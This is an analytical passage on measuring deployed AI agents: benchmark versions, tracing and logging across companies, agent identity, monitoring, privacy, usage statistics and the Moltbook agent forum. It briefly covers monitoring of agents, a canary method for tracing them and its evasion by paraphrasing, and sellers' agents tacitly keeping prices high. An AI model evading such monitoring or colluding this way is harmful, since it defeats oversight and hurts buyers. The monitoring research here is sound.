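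Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tested whether a simple shift could link the two versions. If so, a line through the seven models in the table should have a slope of 1 when both horizons are on a logarithmic scale. The slope was 1.21 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39), so a model with twice another's horizon in 1.0 would typically have 2.3 times the other's in 1.1. This difference alone would shorten a doubling time of 109 days to about 90. Seven models give only a rough estimate, and Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take about 31 models with a similar spread of scores.

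It is hard to say how much of the change came from the new software. METR attributes most of it to the tasks and to random noise. For o3, it published all four combinations of tasks and software:

| o3's horizon in minutes | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 94 | 78 |
| New tasks | 116 | 119 |

There is no single correct way to divide the increase from 94 to 119 minutes between the tasks and the software. If the tasks changed first, they added 22 minutes and the software added 3. If the software changed first, it removed 16 minutes and the tasks added 41. Some of these differences are noise, but o3 and GPT-4o did score significantly better in Vivaria on the old tasks.

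Human time may also be a poor measure of difficulty. When Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed METR's 228 tasks, they found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. An agent therefore needs only a small improvement to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30, and a much larger one to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4's apparent losses include a fall of more than half in its horizon, but that fall was within the range where a slight change in success rate moves the horizon a long way.

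At the other end of the scale, the suite was running out of hard tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes version 1.1 as nearly saturated. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by Cotra (2026) of METR, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. In March it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its results, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

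The suite that Kinniment and colleagues presented in November 2026 was meant to extend this range. According to Newsroom America, it adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Models did worse than people on one new task, which involves scoring philosophical arguments. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

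That is about 110 days, compared with 89 days in version 1.1. The difference doesn't show that progress has slowed, because the two figures come from different tasks and may cover different models and dates. To separate these explanations, METR would need to calculate both doubling times for the same models over the same period. Longer tasks also make human times harder to measure, since few people can be paid to spend weeks on a test, and judgement tasks may not fit a scale of completion times.

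Errors in the human times seem to affect the trend in time horizons less than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-analysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also affect the doubling time. The move from 1.0 to 1.1 shortened the doubling time since 2024 by 19%, so in this case the choice of tasks affected the doubling time more than any variation in the re-analysis did.

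### What to report with a comparison

A published comparison between releases should at least list the tasks that the maintainers added, removed or edited, and give each agent's result on every task. Other people can then recalculate scores on the shared tasks and check whether results on a few of them have shifted much more than on the rest. They should also check that the task results add up to the published score. Bulut found two runs on SWE-bench Verified whose files listed most or all tasks as failed, although their reported scores were 52.8% and 69.6%.

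For each agent, the report needs the exact model version, the scaffold and its version, the number of attempts, and the limits on time and tokens. For tests on live websites, it needs the date and country too. Akkil and colleagues also ask for recordings or screenshots of the runs, so that others can check the grading.

If the comparison uses a statistical link, readers need to know which tasks or agents connect the releases, whether the method can stretch the score scale as well as shift it, and how large the link's error is. That error affects all the converted scores in the same direction, so adding more agents to the chart doesn't average it out. Costa recommends choosing the connecting agents in advance, from several model families and the whole range of old scores. Maintainers would have to run these agents before companies withdraw the underlying models.

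METR met many of these conditions in its January release. It published old and new estimates side by side, explained which models it had left out, and marked the three estimates it had carried over from the old version. People who reproduce the chart should keep such marks, because without them a line through both kinds of points looks like a single series of measurements.

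## What records do deployed agents leave, and who can read them?

The company that runs a deployed agent, the services the agent calls and the other agents it deals with each keep part of the record. How much anyone can learn about the agent therefore depends on what each party logs, how long they keep it and whether they will share it.

### How a trace is built

A trace consists of spans. Each span records one timed step, such as a call to the model or to a tool. All the spans in a trace have the same trace identifier. Each span also has its own identifier and that of the span that started it, which lets software rebuild the order and nesting of the steps. Here is a simplified trace of an agent that buys servers for a company:

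| Span | Started by | Seconds | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: run the buying agent | – | 0–42 | The whole run |
| B: call the model | A | 0–6 | The model decides to look up its spending limit |
| C: look up the limit | A | 6–8 | The tool returns $20,000 |
| D: query the finance database | C | 7–8 | The database answers the tool |
| E: call the seller's agent | A | 8–42 | The seller's agent returns a quote |

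The seller's agent took 34 of the 42 seconds, but this trace doesn't show what it was doing.

Companies can easily combine or compare traces only if they use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that maintains common formats for software records, is developing such names for AI. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for an agent's name, identifier and version, its conversation, and the number of tokens it used. It also defines separate fields for the model that the software requested and the model that produced the response, which helps an operator notice when a provider has changed the model behind a product name.

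However, the conventions only require the record of a successful call to an agent to include the type of operation and the provider, plus a few other fields if they are available. Software records the messages themselves only if the operator turns this on. One company can therefore keep whole conversations while another keeps only timings and token counts, and both follow the conventions. The second company could see that its agent had looked up a spending limit, but perhaps not what the limit was.

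The names are also still changing. According to a version history from the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.37 renamed the field for the provider, and version 1.39 added conventions for the Model Context Protocol. OpenTelemetry tells makers of existing recording software to keep the old names by default so that working systems don't break. A dashboard that searches only for the new provider field will miss agents that still use the old one, so its count can rise simply because operators upgrade. In June 2026 the project moved the AI conventions to their own repository. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that, as of August 21, they were still marked as in development and had no official release.

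### One purchase, several records

The server purchase is based on an example in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. A company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 in an online marketplace. The agent negotiates for a few days with a seller's agent run by another company. Partway through, a manager notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. But the agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal for more than $10,000.

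To connect the two agents' traces, the buyer's software can send its trace identifier with each request, and the seller's software can attach that identifier to its own spans. Honeycomb, which sells software for analysing traces, recommends that the calling agent record the handoff and the called agent record its own steps. This is fairly easy to arrange if one company runs both agents.

The identifier can easily get lost between companies. The seller's system may ignore an identifier from an unknown sender and start a new trace. The marketplace may pass on the text of a message without the technical data that came with it. A negotiation that lasts for days also consists of many runs, which normally have different trace identifiers. A conversation identifier could link them, but each company may assign its own. The Model Context Protocol doesn't solve this, because it covers how agents communicate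 and not how to make their work observable, as *Towards an Agent Operating System* points out.

Both companies have the order number, so they could use it to match their records afterwards. But a study that matched records this way would miss every deal that fell through, because an abandoned negotiation has no order number.

Even with a shared identifier, each party would hold only part of the record:

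| Party | What it can record | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's company | Its agent's steps and the change to the spending limit | How the seller's agent set the price |
| Seller's company | Its agent's steps and its pricing rules | The buyer's spending limit |
| Marketplace | Offers, messages and orders on its site | What either agent did elsewhere |
| Each agent's model provider | The text that the model received and produced | The other agent's reasoning, or whether the servers arrived |

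*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) explains that the company serving an agent can generally see all of its inputs and outputs, while a tool provider sees only what concerns its own service. The company may choose not to store this data. Some cloud providers sell business customers a service without logging, though Google's version at the time still kept logs for 72 hours.

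The buyer's own records are enough to explain this mistake, since they contain the original limit, the correction and the order. If the seller's agent had quoted the wrong price because of an error in its catalogue, the buyer would see only the quote.

Storage limits make it even harder to match the two sides' records. Busy services often keep only a sample of their traces. If each company keeps a random 10%, both halves survive for only 1% of deals. The companies could avoid this by using a shared identifier to decide which traces to keep, so that they both keep the same 10%. The full record of a deal also lasts only until either company deletes its log. If the seller deletes its log after three days, only the buyer's half remains, even if the buyer keeps its own log for a year.

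### Finding out whose agent it is

Chan and colleagues propose three kinds of measures: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier can be as simple as an extra line in the request that an agent sends to a website. It may reveal only that the visitor is an agent, or it may point to a particular agent and its description, called an agent card. The card could list the underlying model and its test results, the agent's tools and permissions, and the people responsible for the agent. The marketplace could have used such a card to check the buyer's spending limit before accepting the order. But if the card were out of date, it would contain the same mistake the agent made.

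Real-time monitoring checks what an agent is doing and can block it, without necessarily storing anything. It is better for privacy than logging, but it can catch only problems people already know how to recognise. Investigators need logs to work out why something went wrong. Some harms take years to appear, so Chan and colleagues suggest that some logs may have to outlast the agents they describe.

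A later paper led by Chan, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), argues that agents need shared external systems, much as the web needs HTTPS. These systems would attribute actions to agents and their users, shape how agents interact, and detect and remedy harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the systems for detecting and remedying harm as less mature.

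Companies have since adopted some of this. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) reports that the Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A), which lets agents find each other and share work, reached version 1.0 in April 2026 and has support from more than 150 organisations. Microsoft began a public preview of Entra Agent ID, its identity system for agents, in November 2025. It remains unresolved whether an agent created on one platform can prove its identity and reputation on another.

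Dey and Viradecha also examined Agentverse, a platform with a public registry of more than 36,000 agents in early 2026. Its search function returns at most 10,000 entries, so one search can show no more than about 28% of the registered agents. Registered agents are also not necessarily active. The platform offers only recent logs and no way to search them, which makes it hard to find out what an agent did months ago.

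Registries mostly cover agents whose operators want others to find them. Reid and colleagues note that a commercial platform has no incentive to issue identities to agents it doesn't run, and that people who host their own agents have no comparable issuer. Identities are also difficult to withdraw. Without a central service that everyone checks, the usual solution is to issue short-lived credentials, which don't suit long-running agents.

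*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace a suspicious agent to the account responsible for it, without requiring every agent to register or constantly show its identity. An investigator places a marker, called a canary, in text that the agent will read. The company that provides the agent then searches its traffic for the canary to find the account. A simple canary is a distinctive piece of wording, and in tests the researchers detected these almost perfectly when operators weren't trying to evade detection. An evasive operator could have the text paraphrased before the agent reads it, so the researchers also designed canaries that depend on meaning, and removing these tends to make the agent worse at its task. The method needs a provider that cooperates and can search its traffic, so it won't identify someone who runs a freely downloadable model at home.

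### When no company controls all the agents

Reid and colleagues divide deployments into three tiers, according to the minimum set of rules that all the interacting agents share:

| Tier | Example | Basis for trust | Who can put the records together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One company's help-desk agents | The company knows where each agent came from | That company |
| Federated governance | Agents from many companies in one marketplace | An agreement that binds all the members | The members, if they share identities and logs |
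| Open environments | Unknown agents meeting on the internet | Checking each claim, or no trust at all | Nobody by default |

The server purchase belongs to the middle tier. For that tier, Reid and colleagues suggest that each company keep and cryptographically sign its own agents' records, with a shared identity system linking the companies' records. Anyone could then check who signed a record and whether it had changed since. But a signature doesn't prove that the recorded event happened, and a company could leave out an embarrassing step before signing. If it left out a message between the companies, the other company's copy would show the omission, but nobody outside could tell that an internal step was missing.

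Some problems would remain invisible even if every company kept perfect records of its own agents. In another of the report's examples, sellers' agents learn separately that competitors match price cuts and often follow price rises. Prices settle well above the competitive level, although the agents never discuss them. The marketplace's operator can see all the prices and could notice the pattern. On the open internet, nobody has such a complete view, and methods for combining partial views from many organisations are at an early stage.

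Reid and colleagues argue for building monitoring of whole populations soon, because it is cheaper to add while common practices are still forming and may be impossible to add later. They don't estimate the costs. They want an agent equivalent of Let's Encrypt, a free service that helped make encrypted connections nearly universal on the web. That comparison partly contradicts their argument, because Let's Encrypt started when the web was already enormous, which shows that infrastructure can sometimes be added late.

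I think a more important reason to start early is that behaviour can't be recorded after the fact. If monitoring begins in 2030, there will be no earlier data to show what normal behaviour looked like.

Setting rules too soon, around today's formats, could also lock in field names that OpenTelemetry is still revising. The need is not yet widespread either, since few of the companies Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 were deliberately connecting agents into larger systems.

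### What practitioners find difficult

The most detailed account of these difficulties comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, draw on three workshops from April and May 2025, which brought together about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme, which produced six categories of monitoring. The last column applies each category to the server purchase:

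| Category | What it checks | In the server purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Does the agent order suitable servers? |
| Operational | Whether the service runs consistently | Do its calls to the marketplace get through? |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Does the manager understand what the agent is about to buy? |
| Security | Whether attackers can exploit or misuse it | Can a seller's message trick the agent? |
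| Compliance | Whether it follows laws and rules | Does the purchase meet the company's legal obligations? |
| Large-scale impacts | Its wider effects on people | Do agents raise prices for everyone? |

The main operational barrier is scattered logs. Communication delays make it worse because nobody can capture every agent's state at once. In the purchase example, the finance system might record the new limit before the marketplace records the order, while the agent is still using the old limit. Someone who merges the logs by time could wrongly conclude that the agent had received the new limit.

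Other barriers are legal and commercial. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't share without consent, and the company may have promised its business customers confidentiality. Companies also want to protect trade secrets and avoid legal trouble, and they have little incentive to report incidents. Even when they do report incidents, counts from different public databases aren't comparable because each database has its own criteria.

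The report records what practitioners said and wrote, but doesn't measure how common or serious each problem is. For instance, human factors came up relatively more often in the workshops than in the papers, possibly because of who attended. Rao and colleagues also cover only individual AI systems and the components around them, which leaves out most of the difficulties of monitoring a whole population of agents.

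### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act applies most of its monitoring duties to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must collect and analyse data on how these systems perform for as long as they are in use. They must report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days of learning of them, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days if the incident is among the most widespread or disruptive. Organisations that use the systems must retain the logs they control for at least six months.

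The Act as passed in 2024 set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most of these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Since August 2025, makers of the most capable general-purpose models have separately had to track and report serious incidents. An agent that buys servers would not normally count as high-risk, so the high-risk rules would probably not require either company in the example to monitor its agent or keep its logs.

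### Publishing totals instead of conversations

A company can also study its records privately and share only summaries. Anthropic does this with Clio, a system that analyses conversations with its Claude models. A language model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. Analysts see the descriptions and group sizes, but not the conversations. Clio leaves out groups that are too small, since describing a rare activity could identify someone.

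This hides individual users fairly well, but also hides rare problems. Suppose two companies each report only groups of at least 50 users, and each has 40 users whose agents exceed their spending limits in the same way. Neither company reports the problem, although it affects 80 people. Groups also don't show which buyer dealt with which seller, so nobody could use them to reconstruct the server purchase.

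Clio's makers acknowledge other limits, which Rao and colleagues quote. The tool can't determine a user's intent with certainty, its findings may not apply to other companies' systems, and conversations don't show all of AI's effects on society.

Chan and colleagues mention a more formal kind of protection called differential privacy. A company adds random noise to each total it publishes, so that the result would be almost equally likely with or without any one record. With a common type of noise, the standard deviation is

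√2 × m / ε,

where m is the most that one protected record or person can change the total, and ε sets the strength of the protection (smaller is stronger). If ε is 0.1 and the company protects single purchases, m is 1 and the standard deviation is about 14. That hardly matters for a total of 10,000 purchases, but it makes a total of five meaningless. If the company instead protects each customer, and one customer's agents can make up to 500 purchases, the standard deviation rises to about 7,100. Agents can do far more in a day than people can, so protecting their owners this way may require much more noise, or a limit on how many actions per owner count towards the total.

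### Who should be able to look?

One argument for outside access is that companies may not look for problems, or may not disclose those they find. A participant in the NIST workshops asked how anyone could trust companies' internal monitoring when there were so many compliance failures. Even an honest company can miss a harm that is spread across many companies. Chan and colleagues give the example of agents that hire staff, where a bias might be hard to see at any one employer but clear across all of them.

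The case against wider access is that records of agents are increasingly records of people. If someone's agent shops, books doctor's appointments and answers messages, its log describes much of that person's private life. Chan and colleagues warn that agents may be easier to watch than people, because so much of their activity passes through a few companies, and that governments or those companies could abuse this. Protecting trade secrets can also benefit customers, not just companies. If competing sellers could read each other's logs, they would learn each other's pricing rules, which could make it easier to keep prices high.

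Much of this conflict is about how access works, and a regulator doesn't need to see everything. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting how detailed the records are and how many any one party can see. For example, a regulator could routinely receive totals and get identifiable records only after convincing an independent adjudicator that it needs them. They also point to financial markets, where a US regulator collects identifying information on traders above a certain volume so it can combine their activity across accounts and brokers.

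Shared identifiers make it harder to balance monitoring and privacy. Separate totals from each marketplace can't show whether the same buyer is behind suspicious purchases in several of them. Finding out requires a way to recognise that buyer in each marketplace, which could also be used to track innocent buyers. Replacing names with codes only partly protects privacy, because the times and details of an agent's activity can still reveal its owner.

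There is also little evidence on how much this access would improve safety. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, of which 78 presented a monitoring method or tool. Only nine of the 78 evaluated it in live use, and 45 had no formal evaluation. A regulator that asks for more detailed records can therefore say fairly precisely what people would have to reveal, but not how many more problems the records would help it catch.

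## How many agents are there, and what are they used for?

Nobody knows how many agents there are, partly because people count different things. Suppose 20 employees of a company have accounts for the same programming agent. At 3 p.m., five of them are each running three copies, and by the end of the day the 20 have started 200 sessions. The company has one agent if we count products, 20 if we count accounts, 15 if we count copies running at 3 p.m., and 200 if we count the day's sessions.

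A regulator who wants to read safety tests needs a list of products, while a railway worried about the load on its website needs the number of running copies. One count is a poor guide to another. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and office work. In one week in June 2026, about two thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran two copies at once, but 28.6% of users inside the company ran five or more at once at some point. An OpenAI employee at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work a day, equivalent to about three copies working around the clock. Account numbers can also overstate the number of people using agents if one person registers many, a particular concern with Moltbook, a social network for agents.

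### Published totals

Some organisations publish totals anyway. The consultancy IDC estimates that 28.6 million agents were active worldwide in 2025 and forecasts 79.4 million for 2026 and 2.2 billion for 2030, according to TMTPost's *IDC：2030年全球活跃Agent数量或将超过22亿个*, a Chinese news item from July 2026. IDC's report is about "daily active agents", a unit proposed by the founder of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The unit is meant to count the agents that complete useful work each day, so an agent that runs all day and fails would presumably be excluded.

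TechNode's *China's active AI agents could reach 197 million by 2030, report says* (2026) estimates that China has 4.95 million active agents in 2026. Together, the two estimates would mean that China has only 6% of the world's agents. That seems low for a country with several large AI companies, so the reports may define an active agent differently.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, use forecasts of memory-chip production to estimate how many agents could run on the computing hardware produced over the next two years. They estimate tens to hundreds of millions on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. These figures count copies running at the same time, so they aren't comparable with IDC's. If IDC's 79.4 million agents each worked for ten minutes a day, only about 550,000 would be running at an average moment.

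### Counting the tools instead

Tools are easier to count than agents because developers publish many of them. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers, covering November 2024 to February 2026. The servers came from GitHub and from Smithery, a directory of MCP servers. A language model sorted the tools by subject and by type. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something, for example by editing a file or sending money. Human reviewers agreed with the model's choice of type 81% of the time.

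Software development and other IT work made up 67% of the tools, and servers mainly for this work accounted for 90% of the downloads. Over the 16 months, the share of downloads that went to action tools rose from 27% to 65%. The number of servers that could handle payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

Public tools can be an early sign of what agents will do. One developer published a server for Google Calendar in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI added the same ability to their chatbots. But a published tool may have no users, and the total includes servers that no longer work.

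Downloads are a better sign of use, though still a rough one. They count installations, so setting up an agent on a new virtual machine every day adds a download each day, but calling an installed tool a thousand times adds none. The data also leave out remote servers and connectors built into chatbots. Stein counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a server has one search tool and nine editing tools, an agent that only searches still adds nine uses of action tools.

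Downloads are also concentrated in a few servers, with 13 accounting for 79.3% of downloads on NPM, one of the two software registries in the study. A single popular server could therefore cause much of the rise in action tools. If a new server with only action tools came to make up half of all downloads, and action tools stayed at 27% of the rest, their overall share would reach 63.5%. Stein attributes the rise mainly to general tools for controlling a browser or a computer, such as Microsoft's Playwright server. The rise may well reflect a real change in what agents do, but it doesn't show that most servers changed, and only 36% of the published tools are action tools.

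### The servers without download data

Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, or 19.9%, to download data. Suppose 90% of the matched servers have some property, such as a download in the past month. If q is the share of unmatched servers with that property, then

share of all servers = 0.199 × 0.90 + 0.801 × q.

Since q can be anything from 0 to 1, the answer lies between 18% and 98%. More precise data on the matched servers would hardly narrow this range, because almost all of the uncertainty comes from the others. Assumptions about the unmatched servers can narrow it:

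| Assumption about the unmatched servers | Share of all servers |
|---|---|
| None | 18–98% |
| They have the property no more often than the matched ones | 18–90% |
| Their share is within 20 points of the matched servers' share | 74–98% |
| Their share is the same | 90% |

The last assumption is doubtful because the matched servers, a fifth of the total, are the ones whose makers packaged them for NPM or PyPI, the registries from which programmers install software. A company that hosts its server remotely has no reason to package it for them, so the matched servers are not a random sample.

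Checking a random sample of the unmatched servers would be better than assuming a value for q. With a sample of 200, the standard error would be at most 3.5 percentage points for q and 2.8 for the overall share. This only works if nearly all 200 can be checked. If 30% of the operators didn't reply and nothing was known about their servers, the range for the overall share would widen again by 24 points.

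This problem doesn't affect the 67% figure, because Stein classified every tool in the collection. It does affect the 90% figure, which is about use. Here the number of missing servers matters less than how much people use them. Let k be the amount of use outside the download data, relative to the use inside it, and let q now be the share of that outside use that is for software. Then

software's share of all use = (0.90 + k × q) / (1 + k).

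| Use outside the data, relative to use inside | Software's possible share of all use |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 82–91% |
| Equal | 45–95% |
| Four times | 18–98% |

Smithery provides a partial check because it also counts uses of remote servers. The main text of Stein's paper gives software's share of use on Smithery as 80%, while an appendix table lists 65% and 75% on different measures. If software makes up between 65% and 90% of the use outside the data, and that use is at most four times the use inside, software's share of all use is between 70% and 90%. This range is much more informative, but it assumes the missing users resemble Smithery's, who are probably more technical than most people.

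### What Anthropic's logs show

A company's own logs record what agents did, not just which tools people installed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses two sets of logs. For Claude Code, Anthropic can follow whole sessions, and it measured how long the agent works in each turn before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from about 25 minutes in late September 2025 to 45 minutes in early January 2026.

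The one-in-a-thousand figure then fell somewhat, possibly because Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February. If the new users took only short turns, the figure would drop even with no change in existing users' behavior.

Anthropic also found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as people no longer approving every action and instead watching the agent and intervening when necessary.

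This is plausible, but comparing users with different amounts of experience doesn't show that individuals changed. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so someone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start. Following the same people over time would show how much of the difference comes from experience.

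Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its API, which other companies use to build agents. Nearly half were for software engineering. A Claude model classified 73% of the calls as having some human involvement and 0.8% of the actions as irreversible. The 73% figure is probably too high, because the model sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

These figures are shares of calls, not of agents. If a programming agent makes 100 calls per task and a restaurant-booking agent makes five, and both do the same number of tasks, programming accounts for 95% of the calls but only half of the tasks. If every call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 55% of runs with 100 calls would include at least one irreversible action. In practice such actions are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, which would lower the 55%. Anthropic has no reliable way to link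 separate API calls into sessions, so it can't convert its figures into shares of agents. It also can't always tell whether an action was real or part of a test.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), from June, covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Writing, fixing and testing code made up 56% of the sessions. The mix changed quickly:

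| Main activity | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing broken code | 33% | 19% |
| Operating software | 14% | 21% |
| Writing documents and analysing data | about 10% | about 20% |

The report covers only interactive sessions, and Anthropic says the excluded non-interactive use is "a substantial share of activity". This could distort the trend. If a company sets up an agent to fix failing code automatically every night, that work is no longer in the sample, and fixing code looks less common even though the agent may be doing more of it.

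### Codex and public session logs

Johnston and colleagues provide similar data for OpenAI. Codex's weekly users grew more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1, 2026, and software work was the most common use. Codex's share of use is much larger when measured by output tokens (the small units of text that models generate) than by users. Among people in organisations who used either ChatGPT or Codex over four weeks, 17.3% used Codex, but it produced 63.3% of the output tokens. Among individual users, fewer than 1% used Codex, but it produced 16.5% of the tokens.

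The study treats Codex as an agent and ChatGPT as a chatbot, though it notes that the distinction isn't absolute. In one week, 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used an external tool. If ChatGPT had more than 2.8 times as many turns as Codex, which seems very likely, most tool-using turns were in the product it counts as a chatbot. Many of those were presumably simple web searches, so tool use alone is a poor definition of an agent too.

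People also seem to give Codex larger jobs. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of individual users who sent at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. A model estimated these times from the requests of a small sample of users who let OpenAI train on their data. This share would also rise if people sent more requests, since any one of them could be an eight-hour job.

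Outside researchers can study sessions that developers make public. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with programming agents, containing more than 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls. That is about nine calls per prompt, close to Anthropic's figure of around ten actions per prompt in Claude Code. The agent wrote nearly all the code that the developer saved to the project in 41% of the sessions, and people wrote all of it in 25%.

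*AgentLogs* (2026) points out that developers had to install a logging tool to appear in SWE-chat, which limited it to a few hundred projects and favoured successful sessions. AgentLogs avoids this by collecting the logs that GitHub displays for agents working on public projects. However, nearly all its sessions come from GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, and neither dataset covers private company code.

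### What developers disclose about their products

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 products, chosen from 95 candidates. Each was publicly available at the end of 2025, could carry out a range of tasks with limited supervision, and met a test of importance, such as having a developer worth at least $1 billion. Twelve are chat applications, 13 are platforms for automating business processes and five are browser agents. The previous edition listed 67 systems, and the number fell because the rules for inclusion became stricter. Another directory lists more than 600.

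The index records what developers publish, so it is most useful for studying disclosure. Of the 240 safety entries (eight for each product), 135 have no public information. Only four products have safety documents about the agent itself and not just the model inside it. For 25 of the 30 products, the developers disclose no results from internal safety tests. They may have run such tests, so the share of products with internal testing could be from 17% to 100%. Staufer and colleagues invited the companies to correct their entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments.

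The index is much less informative about use. It lists 12 products advertised for research and 11 for business automation, but advertising doesn't show what customers do with them. Its rules exclude agents that only write code, so it provides no evidence for or against the finding that software is the main use. It also omits agents that companies build for internal use.

Websites could in principle count the agents that visit them, but only seven of the 30 products publish stable identifiers and network addresses that a website can check. A count based on these would miss the six products that deliberately look like an ordinary Chrome browser.

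### Is software development the main use?

Stein compared the MCP downloads with earlier studies of agents and the platforms they run on. OpenRouter gives developers access to many companies' models, and Comet is a browser agent made by Perplexity.

| Data | Unit | Share for computing and mathematical work |
|---|---|---|
| Public MCP tools | Downloads | 92% |
| OpenRouter | Tokens | 58% |
| Claude API | Uses | 52% |
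| Comet | Queries | 30% |

Computing is the largest of the listed fields in every row, and software also leads in the Codex data. This suggests that software and other computing work was the largest recorded use of agents on these services in late 2025 and the first half of 2026, but it doesn't show that most agents write software. Computing's share is lowest for Comet, the only one of the four that isn't mainly for developers. The result also depends on how uses are categorized. The original study of Comet grouped queries by topic and found that productivity and learning dominated.

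Most of these sources overrepresent technical users in the same way, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A random survey of the public would cover people missing from the logs, but Stein notes that surveys often fail to separate agents from chatbots. Surveys might work better if they asked whether software had booked, bought or sent something for the respondent in the past week, instead of asking about "agents".

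The evidence for growth is stronger. Monthly MCP downloads rose from about 80,000 to 14 million in 13 months, and Codex and Claude Code both gained users quickly. Some of this growth could come from people switching from products that these sources don't cover, but there is no sign that use of those products fell by enough to offset it.

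## What did the first large public network of agents show?

Moltbook is a public forum where AI agents write posts, comment and vote, while people are only meant to watch. It opened in late January 2026 and works like Reddit, with thousands of topic communities called submolts. Most records of deployed agents are private, but anyone could download Moltbook's posts, and several research teams did so within days. Their findings differ on how many agents took part, whether the agents influenced each other, and how much of the content came from people.

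Most agents reach Moltbook through OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent running on its owner's computer. As Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Form Without Function*, the owner installs an instruction file from Moltbook that adds the site to the agent's "heartbeat", a timer that starts a checklist of recurring jobs. At each heartbeat the agent downloads Moltbook's current checklist, reads the feed, and may write something. The owner also writes files that set the agent's personality and rules. *When Agents Talk* (2026) therefore describes these agents as closer to programmable personas than to independent actors.

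Activity on Moltbook declined quickly. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, followed the site until October 6 and found that the number of weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 at launch, then fell by more than a factor of ten. Meta bought Moltbook on March 10, and *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), a public dataset, shows no visible change in activity around that date. A change that Moltbook made to its checklist at the start of March had a much larger effect. The number of daily posts halved afterward, according to Zerhoudi and colleagues.

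### Counting the agents

Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million registered agents in early February, and *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reproduces a homepage that shows 2.8 million. De Marzo and colleagues found that only 184,909 agents had written anything by October. They put this at about 12% of registered accounts, but they compared eight months of activity with a registration total from the first weeks. The share is less than 7% if the total is 2.8 million.

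Registering an agent took a single request to the site, so a short script could create thousands. The security company Wiz found that Moltbook had left its database open to anyone, and that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents. That is an average of 88 each, but a typical owner could have had a very different number. If one person had registered a million of the agents, the others would have averaged about 29 each.

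Researchers who counted only visible activity also got very different totals. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) and *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) covered the first 12 days. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) covered two weeks, and *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combined ten public datasets from the first month.

| Study | Data until | Posts | Agents |
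|---|---|---|---|
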